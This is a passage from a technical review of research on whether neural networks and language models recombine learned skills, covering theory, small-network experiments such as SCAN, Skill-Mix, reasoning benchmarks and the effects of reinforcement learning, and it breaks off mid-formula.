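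Kernel models can also fail on tasks they could solve in principle. When they learn to add hidden numbers, they partly memorise each training pair instead of learning only what each item contributes, and in one example this shrinks the answers for new pairs to two-thirds of their true size. Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar shrinkage in deep image networks. In another task, a context signal indicated which of two features to use, but the signal alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers. The image networks relied on that shortcut and did worse than chance on new combinations. The impossibility result is narrower than these findings, since it may not apply to networks that develop new features during training.

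### Arora and Goyal's theory

These conditions are hard to check for language models because nobody has sorted their training text into skills. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) avoids this problem by starting from prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable because a human writer could continue a text in several ways. The rest, the excess loss, roughly halves each time the model and its training data both grow tenfold.

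The theory assumes that understanding a piece of text takes *k* skills, drawn at random from a very large set. Take the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To say who feared violence, a reader has to interpret a pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal also assume that multiple-choice questions, such as one asking who feared violence, can test understanding, and that a model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss.

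A model that fails on 10% of texts could, in principle, fail on every text that needs certain skills. But only a limited share of skills can have failure rates far above 10%, because each text mixes skills at random, so any large set of failed texts involves many different skills. If each text needs 8 skills, the paper's formula guarantees that at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of at most about 31%. If each text needs 16, that limit falls to about 24%. These guarantees are loose, but they hold even if no one knows what the skills are.

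Arora and Goyal extend the result to combinations of skills by joining several texts and treating them as one. They find that halving the excess loss gives the model the same guarantee for pairs of skills that it previously had for single skills. Another halving extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. In their illustration, a model is good at 10,000 individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then be good at most groups of eight. There are about 10³² such groups, so it can have seen only a tiny fraction of them.

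This is a good argument against the idea that language models can only repeat combinations from their training data, but it relies heavily on the assumption that skills are mixed at random. Each group of eight skills may be new, but it comes from the same distribution as the training text, and the theory doesn't guarantee anything about tasks from a different distribution. Particular combinations can also still fail, since the guarantee covers only most of them. Competence here means answering questions about a text, which is different from carrying out eight operations in the right order. Skill-Mix, a later test, requires models to write text that uses several named skills at once. The theory also doesn't specify what happens inside the model, so the same competence could come from a general search procedure or from a library of skills.

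### Composing functions in one pass

Even a model that has learned the right parts needs enough computation to apply them in order. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists everyone's mother and everyone's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a single transformer layer cannot answer such questions reliably if the lists are long enough.

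A layer gathers information through units called attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average over the words in the prompt. When the layer processes "John", it has not yet determined that his mother is Helen, so it can't select Helen's profession and would need to collect everyone's. If there are *n* people and *n* possible professions, the full list takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. A layer with *H* heads, each passing on *d* + 1 numbers of *b* bits, can carry only *H*(*d* + 1)*b* bits. With 32 heads, 128 for *d* and 16-bit numbers, the list exceeds this limit at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and randomly chosen lists, the layer must get at least 17% of answers wrong.

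Real models have many layers, so a later layer can look up Helen after an earlier one has found her. But *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the limit to *L* layers, using a task that applies *L* functions in sequence. Peng and colleagues also show that a transformer of fixed depth needs very little working memory to produce one answer. If a widely believed conjecture about memory is true, such a transformer cannot solve every large instance of certain problems, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. They caution that such results apply only above some unknown problem size.

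Writing out intermediate steps removes part of the obstacle. Once the model has written "John's mother is Helen", the name is in its input, and the next pass can look up Helen's profession directly. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier theory showing that a chain of thought effectively makes a transformer deeper. The paper's own analysis adds that a model has to match each example it receives to the right step of the task.

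Abedsoltan and colleagues show the benefit of written steps on a small puzzle. Two secret positions in a string of ten bits determine the answer, which is 1 if exactly one of those bits is 1. The model has to infer the rule from examples. The researchers kept some of the 45 possible pairs of positions out of training. Without written steps, a transformer did only slightly better than chance on the unseen pairs, no matter how many others it had trained on. When the examples also showed the first secret bit before the answer, its accuracy became nearly perfect.

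But the number of steps can grow with the problem, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Peng and colleagues prove that, for long enough chains of functions, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to the square root of *n*/(*Hdb*).

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) makes a stronger claim, which applies even when models write out their steps. It argues that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the function a transformer learns can match certain compositional rules perfectly over a finite range but must depart from them on infinitely many more complex cases. The paper calls the learned function a "mirage" and concludes that no benchmark score can show that a model has learned the rule. Any physical computer must also depart from an unlimited rule somewhere, because its memory is finite,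 so the practical question is where the range ends. In an experiment the paper cites, T5, an older language model, received extra training on nested phrases such as "the cup on the table in the kitchen" and learned to analyse them only up to the depth of nesting in the extra examples.

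## Experiments on small networks trained from scratch

Many experiments on recombination go back to the 1988 argument over systematicity, when neural networks could do very little with language. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the systematicity of human language. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a huge phrase book might be able to say one but not the other, because each entry can be learned separately.

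1. Human thought is systematic in the same way. Nobody has a mind that can hold only 74 unrelated thoughts.
2. This regularity is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it. If the mind builds a thought from separate symbols for John, the girl and loving, and each symbol keeps its meaning wherever it appears, the same symbols also make the reversed thought.
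4. A neural network doesn't explain it. Nothing in a network's design forces it to represent both thoughts with the same parts, so it could have one ability and lack the other.
5. So, at the level of thought, the mind is not a neural network, although a network might be the machinery on which a symbolic system runs.

An experiment on behaviour alone can't refute the whole argument because, given the concession in step 5, a network that handled every arrangement correctly might simply be running a symbolic system. But experiments can answer the question in step 4 of whether a network trained on some arrangements will also handle the others.

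Small networks are well suited to this question because the experimenter writes every training example and so knows exactly which combinations are new. But these networks have learned nothing else, so their failures don't show that a model trained on a large part of the internet would also fail. Their successes may also depend on how simple and regular the training data is.

### A miniature command language

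*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of basic actions, such as walking, jumping and turning left.

In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" means that the second half is carried out first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times, which makes eight actions. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping, so the correct answer is eleven actions long. A network that had learned what each word does could translate every command in the language by recombination alone, without goal-directed search.

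Lake and Baroni tested 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and was then standard in machine translation. They split the commands between training and testing in several ways.

| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that command alone | 90.3% |
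| Combinations with "jump", after training on that command alone | 1.2% |

The random test was fairly easy because the parts of a test command had usually appeared in training in other combinations. Still, a network trained on just 4% of the commands translated about 93% of the rest correctly, though one trained on 1% translated only about 5% correctly.

The networks did poorly on long commands partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still got only 22.8% of the longest commands right.

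The difference between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative. In both tests, the network saw the new command on its own many times and all the other verbs in every kind of combination. But the action of turning left also appears in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the network had plenty of practice combining it with other actions. It had seen the jump action only as the answer to "jump".

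Even the success with "turn left" was inconsistent. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that networks, unlike people, could have this kind of gap.

The 1.2% figure probably understates the networks' ability. As Lake and Baroni acknowledged, training a network on "jump" only in isolation gives it little evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". They therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. The networks could learn to recombine the word, but only gradually, whereas someone who understood the rule for "twice" could apply it to a new verb immediately.

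### Practice at recombining

Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might do better if they trained on many small languages with similar rules. Six years later, they tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a method they called meta-learning for compositionality.

A small transformer trained on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one episode, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the last colour three times", but in the next, both words would mean something else. In each episode, the network received worked examples and a new instruction, and had to produce the right answer. Because the meanings kept changing, memorising them did not help, and the network had to become good at working them out from the examples and combining them. After training, its connections stayed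 fixed, and it had to handle a new grammar using only the examples it was given.

For comparison, 25 people learned a language of this kind from 14 examples. "Dax", "wif" and "lug" meant red, green and blue. "Blicket" put the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped the phrases before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green.

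People answered new instructions correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. Some of this similarity was deliberate, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. The 82.4% comes from sampling the network's answers at random. The most successful network got everything right when it gave its top choice each time.

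The method also greatly reduced errors on one SCAN test. With ordinary training, the same type of transformer failed on 99.27% of new combinations with "jump". With the new method, in which words changed meaning between episodes, it failed on 0.22%. But it failed on every command in the length test. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, but doesn't help a standard network with episodes that differ from them. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar success on another task, in which a network handled pairings of colours and animals missing from its study examples.

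### Does the network behave systematically?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. Ignoring which words and colours stood for what, they found that 179 of the 200 used a set of rules for combining words that had already appeared in training. The network might therefore have memorised common sets of rules and learned to match words to them.

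They also ran the trained network ten times on every instruction in these grammars. On the three worst grammars, it was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. The worst grammar had one word that doubled a colour and another that tripled it. The doubling word appeared in one example, which applied both words to a single circle and produced six circles. Tripling makes three circles, so the other word has to double them. The network often treated the doubling word as a second word for tripling, even though that would have produced nine circles.

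These are the worst 3 cases out of 200, so they reveal little about the network's usual accuracy, but they show that it could infer a meaning that contradicted an example it had been given. Woydt and colleagues attribute this to the network having to answer directly, without a chance to check its guesses. They argue that training should require models to test and correct the rules they infer, and they regard reinforcement learning for language models that reason in steps as important progress.

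Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the network on the grammar from the human experiment. They generated 100 new instructions and tried each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. Arbitrary details affected its performance. On one kind of instruction, it was right 62% of the time when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, but only 16% when the colour was yellow. Shuffling the order of the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

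The network also depended heavily on the range of rules it had practised. The rules in training always produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn a rule that repeated a colour nine times, which might just be another failure on long answers, but it also could not learn a rule that left the colour as it was. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably repeat a colour four times, even though it had practised shorter and longer repetitions. They didn't give these new tests to people, so human accuracy on them is unknown, but a person who can repeat a colour three or five times could presumably also repeat it four times.

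Fodor and Pylyshyn's other objection would apply even if the network never made a mistake. Imagine a language with only four sentences: "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A list of all four is enough to handle the language, but it doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four sentences and nobody knows just three. Lake and Baroni's results don't provide the kind of explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

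This seems right as a reading of the 1988 argument, but that argument is about how to explain human minds. Behaviour matters more for judging what AI systems can do. The experiments show that practice can make a small network better at recombining what it has learned, but the network may apply this skill unevenly, and only to rules much like the ones it practised on.

### Variety matters more than quantity

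In the SCAN experiments, the networks improved when they saw "jump" in more combinations. Later studies tested whether this kind of variety matters more than the total amount of data.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which create an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Four shapes and eight colours gave 32 combinations. The researchers kept the total number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations the images covered. When 10,000 images covered 24 of the combinations, or roughly 400 images each, the models drew the other eight correctly every time. The models did worse when the same number of images covered fewer combinations. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve the results.

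In another test, the researchers varied the number of shapes and colours. When each shape appeared in training with about two colours, accuracy on new pairings was near 40%. With six or more colours per shape, it was 100%.

Variety didn't help with every pair of skills. Models that had to draw a given number of a given shape did badly even after training on three-quarters of the combinations. Most of these pictures contained touching objects, which the measuring program counted as one.

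New combinations were also much easier for the models than values outside the training range. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, the models could draw circles of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Eight times as many training images made no real difference. In some cases, an unfamiliar value for one property also caused the models to get a familiar value for another wrong. When asked to place a circle outside the area covered in training, they drew it at the right size only 8.9% of the time, even though the requested sizes were within the training range.

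Networks that recognise images show the same pattern. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained networks to identify two features of a picture, such as colour and shape (*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, 2025). When the training images covered few combinations of these features, accuracy dropped by 60–80% on unseen combinations, even with four times as many images. Networks trained on more than three-quarters of the combinations were over 90% accurate on the rest in most of the datasets.

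In these more successful networks, the internal representation of a picture was close to a sum of two parts, one for each feature. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the sum is exact and the parts are sufficiently independent, a classifier that has seen each colour and each shape in two combinations can handle all the others. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it could learn from 200 combinations and handle the remaining 9,800. But the networks developed this structure only after seeing most of the combinations, so the theorem doesn't mean that they can learn the structure itself from so few.

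The share of combinations that networks need to see in training seems to fall as the number of parts grows. This matters because recombination would save very little training if they always needed three-quarters of the combinations. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learned to follow instructions made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. In every case, it trained on a third of the possible instructions. With 180 possible instructions, it succeeded on 85.1% of the unfamiliar ones, but with 48 it succeeded on only 29%. Each verb appeared in about ten training instructions in the larger set and about four in the smaller one. This fits the results with shapes and colours, where accuracy also depended on how many different partners each part had.

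### Is scale enough?

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) seems at first to contradict these findings. In each task, the learner had to reproduce the outputs of a small network built by combining a few modules, each a fixed set of connection strengths. The learner was an ordinary network with no special design for combining modules. With 16 modules and up to three per task, it explained at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on new tasks, even when it had to infer the task from a few examples. The number of training tasks it needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

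However, Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks, whereas Uselis and colleagues added more images of the same combinations. The larger networks in Redhardt's study also succeeded only if every module appeared in training and no group of modules was always kept apart from the rest. The team first posted the paper as *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and later softened "leads" to "can lead". For a task of translating questions into database queries, *-CFQ* (2020) found that more training data kept helping, but recombination remained difficult at every training set size tested.

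In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did better on new tasks, even though they have more room to memorise. The researchers take this as evidence that training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove that the number of units a network needs for a given level of accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible tasks grows far faster. In these tasks, a compact way of combining modules was enough without general search, which bears on the argument that a preference for compact solutions should lead training to produce such search.

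A repeat of the experiments used a simple grid world, where each task combined several preferences and the network had to learn the best way to act on them. The network again succeeded on new combinations. A network can therefore act well on a goal it wasn't trained on by recombining what it learned from other goals, although the experiment doesn't rule out some form of search inside the network.

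Outside such experiments, training data rarely cover combinations so evenly. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple", were rare or absent in LAION-400M, a huge collection of images with captions. They also tested image models already trained on large datasets. These models handled new combinations better than networks trained from scratch, but they became reliable only when the small classifier added on top had trained on a wide variety of combinations.

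## Tests of pretrained language models

Unlike the small networks trained on SCAN, a large language model may have trained on trillions of tokens that its developer never releases. If it correctly answers a question that looks new, it may have seen a very similar one in training. One way to address this problem is to draw tasks at random from a pool so large that no training set could contain more than a small part of it.

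### Skill-Mix

In *SKILL-MIX* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues started with a list of language skills, such as metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; so Q"). Every skill appeared on Wikipedia, so any model's training data probably covered each one separately. For each task, they picked *k* skills and a topic at random. The model had to write a short text on the topic that used all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences.

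The number of ways to choose *k* skills from *N* grows roughly like *N* to the power *k*. With 1,000 skills, there are about 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five. Yu and colleagues used 101 skills and 100 topics, which still gives 79 million sets of five skills and, when each set is paired with each topic, nearly 8 billion tasks.

One task asked for a short text about duelling that used metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and the statistical syllogism, an argument from what is true of most members of a group. GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a duellist who said his victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as a falling object reaching the ground. The duellist claimed to be nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and said that only an uneven battlefield could make him lose. The answer was four sentences long instead of three, but GPT-4 corrected this when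 asked to check its work. Yu and colleagues tried some four-skill tasks themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

A grading model gave one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit, for a maximum of *k* + 3. It graded each text three times, and the majority decided each point. Models had three attempts at each task, and only the best counted. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which GPT-4 gave each model full marks. Yu and colleagues generally stopped testing a model once its score was close to zero.

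| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42 | 22 | 9 | 8 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Falcon-180B | 27 | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Qwen-14B | 16 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Tigerbot-70B | 6 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
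| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The percentages depend heavily on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B gave its own texts full marks on 47% of three-skill tasks, while GPT-4 gave them full marks on 2%. Spot checks suggested that GPT-4 was the more accurate grader, but human graders also disagreed a lot with one another.

Yu and colleagues also ran a stricter version, which left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it. GPT-4 then got full marks on 12% of five-skill tasks and 8% of six-skill tasks. To find out whether it could have copied these combinations, they estimated how often the skills and topics appear in a large public collection of training text. The average skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%, and the collection has at most 50 billion passages. If skills and topics appear independently, the expected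 number of passages with a particular topic and five particular skills is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7% of the five-skill combinations appear in the collection. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on all of those, more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations.

This result is fragile, because GPT-4's real training data is unknown and the researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills. The same group later estimated that a training set of 2 trillion tokens would contain 11% of five-skill combinations, barely below GPT-4's success rate of 12%. The evidence from six skills is much stronger. By the same calculation, the training set would contain well under 1% of six-skill combinations, while GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of those successes should be new combinations.

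All the models in the table are now badly out of date. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 22 newer ones on 820 problems that each require several kinds of reasoning at once. They kept the problems private until the tests were over. One problem adds weights to the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, so the textbook solution no longer works. Most of the lowest-ranked models answered without a reasoning step. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.17 with reasoning and −0.85 without it, where all the results spanned about 3 points. Patel and colleagues did not test the component skills separately, so a wrong answer could also mean that a model lacked one of them.

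### Practice with two and three skills

Training can make small models much better at Skill-Mix. For *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao, Kaur and colleagues trained two small open models on about 14,000 texts in which GPT-4 had used one, two or three skills and earned full marks. The training texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills, while other skills, such as logic and everyday physics, appeared only on their own.

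The models then had to combine these other skills. The table shows how often Mistral-7B got full marks before training, after training only on texts with one skill, and after training on all the texts.

| Skills to combine | Before training | Single skills only | One, two and three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 64% | 86% |
| 3 | 8% | 20% | 49% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | 1% | 4% | 13% |

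The model improved at combining four and five skills, although its training texts never combined that many. Most of the improvement on three or more skills came from practice at combining skills, since training on single skills helped much less. LLaMA-2-13B showed the same pattern but remained weaker, rising from 4% to 37% on three skills and from 0% to 2% on five. Scores were higher when Claude 3 Opus graded the answers instead, but practice with combinations still helped.

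Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned combining as a general skill, much as Lake and Baroni's network did when it was trained on thousands of small grammars. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds, and they note that the skills are closely related.

Training on arbitrary combinations of skills may not help a model with ordinary requests. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026), Wei, Du and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that could already follow instructions. Training on 4,000 examples with randomly mixed skills lowered the model's score on a test of complex instructions from 34.2 to 30.8, while the same number of examples with skills chosen from related groups raised it to 36.3.

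### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an influential early argument that language models recombine skills poorly. They chose tasks that people solve by repeating simple steps, such as long multiplication and logic puzzles in which clues reveal who lives in which house. Like He and colleagues, they represented each problem as a graph of steps. The steps for 7 × 49, for example, are to multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write the 3 and carry the 6, multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343.

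Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved almost all new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments of solutions they had already seen. The whole series of steps leading to an intermediate result had appeared in the training data more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. When the model correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its solutions still contained at least one mistake in the written steps.

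The first finding is only a correlation, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge. A model that had really learned to multiply might also do better on steps it had practised more. If the stored fragments are as small as 7 × 9 = 63, joining them in a new order is a form of recombination. The experiments do show that these models joined the fragments unreliably, and that mistakes in early steps caused mistakes in later ones.

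Later models do much better at multiplication if they can write out their reasoning. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplication problems right to 15 significant digits when it reasoned at length, but only 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, got only 42.2% right even at its highest setting.

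Larger models also make different kinds of mistakes than smaller ones. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examines multiplication by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smaller models did best on problems that were common in their training text. The larger ones made more mistakes that left the last digit correct, and had particular trouble with carrying. People make similar mistakes in long multiplication, so this is some evidence that the larger models had learned a procedure.

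Logic puzzles are also much less of an obstacle now. In June 2026, OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, had the best score on the leaderboard of ZebraLogic, a standard set of such puzzles, with 91.7%. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports 97.9% for a system in which a fairly small language model uses a learned skill to translate the clues into formal constraints, and a conventional program written by humans searches for the solution. But reasoning models can still be easy to distract. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), irrelevant clues lowered o3-mini's accuracy on one size of puzzle by about 15 percentage points.

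### Joining two facts without written steps

Many of these gains depend on models writing out their reasoning. Without it, models can have trouble combining just two facts, a task researchers call two-hop reasoning. For example, a model may know that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. But if it has to answer immediately, it may still fail to name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death.

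A model can sometimes answer correctly without combining the relevant facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, just because her name often appears near it. The researchers therefore left out questions whose starting point (here, Johansson) and answer might have appeared together in training.

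*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes teaching invented facts to models, including GPT-4o, which ensures that the models had not already seen those facts combined in training. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a small eight-layer transformer. They taught it many single facts but used only some of them in two-step training examples. The model could then combine new pairs of facts if the second fact had already appeared in a two-step example. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

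By the fifth layer, the network had usually found the intermediate answer, such as 86 in the Tesla question. The upper layers then had to look up the second fact. But when the network learned single facts, its lower layers looked them up and its upper layers only turned the result into an output, so the upper layers never learned to look up facts that appeared only on their own. When Zhang and colleagues made the network run the same four layers twice, it could combine the facts in every kind of pair they tested. This supports Vendrov's point that ordinary transformers are limited because they can't reuse their own parts within one prediction.

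The ability to recombine learned skills emerges slowly in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked when one of those others was born. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

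Frontier models are better but still unreliable. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, on questions about real facts, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written steps. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. A three-hop question needs two joins instead of one, so if each join independently had a 60% chance of working, Gemini would get about 36% of three-hop questions right, which is close to its actual 34%.

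### Skills that appear only in the prompt

Like Lake and Baroni's network, a language model can learn a skill from examples in its prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this ability with prompts in which an asterisk before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap the words". With both symbols, "rich humble" should become "proud poor". The models had already learned about opposites and word order, but they had to learn from the prompt what the symbols meant and how to use them together.

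Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models on nine combinations of this kind. Examples that used both skills helped, as expected, but examples of the separate skills usually made the models worse at combining them. When the number of examples of each skill rose from 2 to 30, one 13-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell by 7.5%. The models often followed the pattern of only one kind of example, replacing the words with their opposites but not swapping them.

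Written steps did not necessarily help, because the models could apply a skill at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each single-skill example as a two-step solution with one step marked as missing, which was consistent with their theoretical analysis. The largest models in the study had about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

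### Harder problems, new combinations and new methods in mathematics

In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues use 40 problem generators to test three kinds of generalization in mathematics.

- **Exploratory generalization** means using a familiar method on a harder problem. After learning to count rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, a model might have to do the same for a 12-sided figure.
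- **Compositional generalization** has its usual meaning. For example, a model might practise finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials, then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
- **Transformative generalization** means giving up a familiar method for a different one. Suppose a model has learned to count the words that can be made from a few letters by listing cases. It then has to count the words of length *n* that use only *a*, *b* and *c*, with no letter appearing more than *n* − 1 times. Listing cases is hopeless for large *n*, but there are 3ⁿ words in total and only three break the rule, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

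Sun and colleagues first tested four reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The models did well on the easiest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. Calculation errors only partly explained the drop. On one type of problem, DeepSeek-R1 spent about 65% of its written reasoning on calculation at the easiest level and less than 40% at the hardest, where it guessed more. It also often found the right answer to an easy problem, then kept reasoning and rejected it.

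To control what a model had practised, the researchers then used RL to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 problems for each test. It got much better at the methods it practised and somewhat better at harder versions of the same problems. On logic puzzles, for example, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. But when it practised two methods separately, its accuracy on problems that combined them rarely rose by more than about 6 points, and didn't change on the polynomial problems. The largest gain was 15 points, for two closely related methods.

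Training helped even less on problems that needed a different method, where accuracy often stayed at zero. In one case, the model solved 70% of such problems before training, and practice with the familiar method lowered this by 30 percentage points. So practice can strengthen one skill while making the model worse at recognising when to use another. These failures don't show that the model lacked the necessary skills, because it may have learned the other methods in pretraining. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions, for example, is a standard technique.

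Later models can solve many olympiad-level problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), GPT-5 answered 65.6% of the problems correctly, and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think answered 80.0%. Both did worst at combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where they scored 46.4% and 69.0%. On *ComBench* (2026), which tests olympiad combinatorics with full proofs and explicit constructions, GPT-5.5, since replaced by newer models, averaged 65.4%. Unlike OMEGA, these tests don't control which methods a model has practised, so they don't show how much of its success comes from recombining learned skills.

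## Experiments on reinforcement learning after pretraining

The mixed results of RL on OMEGA don't settle whether RL builds new procedures out of skills the model learned in pretraining or only makes the model more likely to use procedures it could already produce occasionally. If RL only does the latter, pretraining determines which problems a model can solve, and RL makes it solve them more reliably.

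### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models, meaning models before RL, with the same models after RL on problems with checkable answers. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% with 128 attempts per problem (pass@128).

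For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises this to 90% for one problem but lowers it to zero for the other. The average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already write the solutions that the RL-trained models produced. They concluded that current RL methods make good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did increase the range of problems that models could solve.

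A model given hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and at least one of its correct answers had valid reasoning for 24 of them. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

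The way RL learns from attempts helps explain these results. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets the score

(*r* − *m*) / *s*,

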